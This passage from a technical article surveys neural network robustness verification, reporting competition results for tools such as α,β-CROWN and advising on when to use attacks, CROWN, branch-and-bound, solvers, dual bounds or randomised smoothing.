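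At the larger radius, only about 1.3% of the checks are unfinished, so a perfect verifier could raise the regular network's certified accuracy to at most 36.83%. The main obstacle there is the network itself, which misclassifies over 40% of unchanged images. α,β-CROWN has found real counterexamples for most of the other uncertified images.

Progress at this radius has been modest. The 2019 dual approach certified 29.21% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 0.03, and the 2026 figure is 35.49% at the slightly larger radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

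The competition also tested verifiers on 60 properties of these six networks, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the properties, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved no properties, so even networks trained for verification can need splitting.

### Choosing a method for a task and a budget

A user should nearly always start with an attack. It takes seconds, and a counterexample makes any further work on that property unnecessary.

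CROWN is a good first choice for checking thousands of images with little computing power, and α-CROWN is a good next step for the images that CROWN can't prove robust. Interval bounds are even faster, but they are mainly useful for networks trained with them. If most of the bounds are far above zero, running α-CROWN for longer is unlikely to help much.

Branch-and-bound on a graphics processor is the best general option for a ReLU network with a budget of minutes per property. The top four competition tools all combine fast bounds with some form of splitting. None of the thirteen teams listed semidefinite bounds or randomised smoothing among its methods, so the competition offers no evidence about either.

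Verification time can vary widely between properties of the same network. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 15 of 18 properties in less than 27 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds. It therefore makes sense to give every property a short time limit first, then spend the remaining time on those still unresolved.

If the network has only a few inputs, splitting the input box often works better than splitting neurons, and input splitting can be used with any activation function. Networks with two to five inputs were among the easiest in the competition. Several tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, typically in a few seconds.

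SMT and mixed-integer solvers are most useful for small piecewise linear networks or as components of a larger verifier. For instance, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer solving on some smaller networks after computing tight neuron bounds with α-CROWN.

The dual bound is the better choice when the problem doesn't fit these tools, for example because the inputs are discrete or the activation function is unusual. It is also convenient when the user needs a certificate that a separate program can check. It works best for properties that hold by a wide margin.

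When perturbations are limited by Euclidean length, SDP-CROWN's semidefinite bounds for ReLU networks can be far tighter than those from ordinary bound propagation. For networks too large for any of these verifiers, randomised smoothing may be the only practical option, provided the user can accept a small chance of error and many runs of the network per prediction.

Retraining the network, if still possible, is often worth trying before buying more computing time, although it may lower standard accuracy. If a false proof would be dangerous, the user should check the result with a second, independently written verifier or a proof checker, because even the competition's winner gave a wrong answer.
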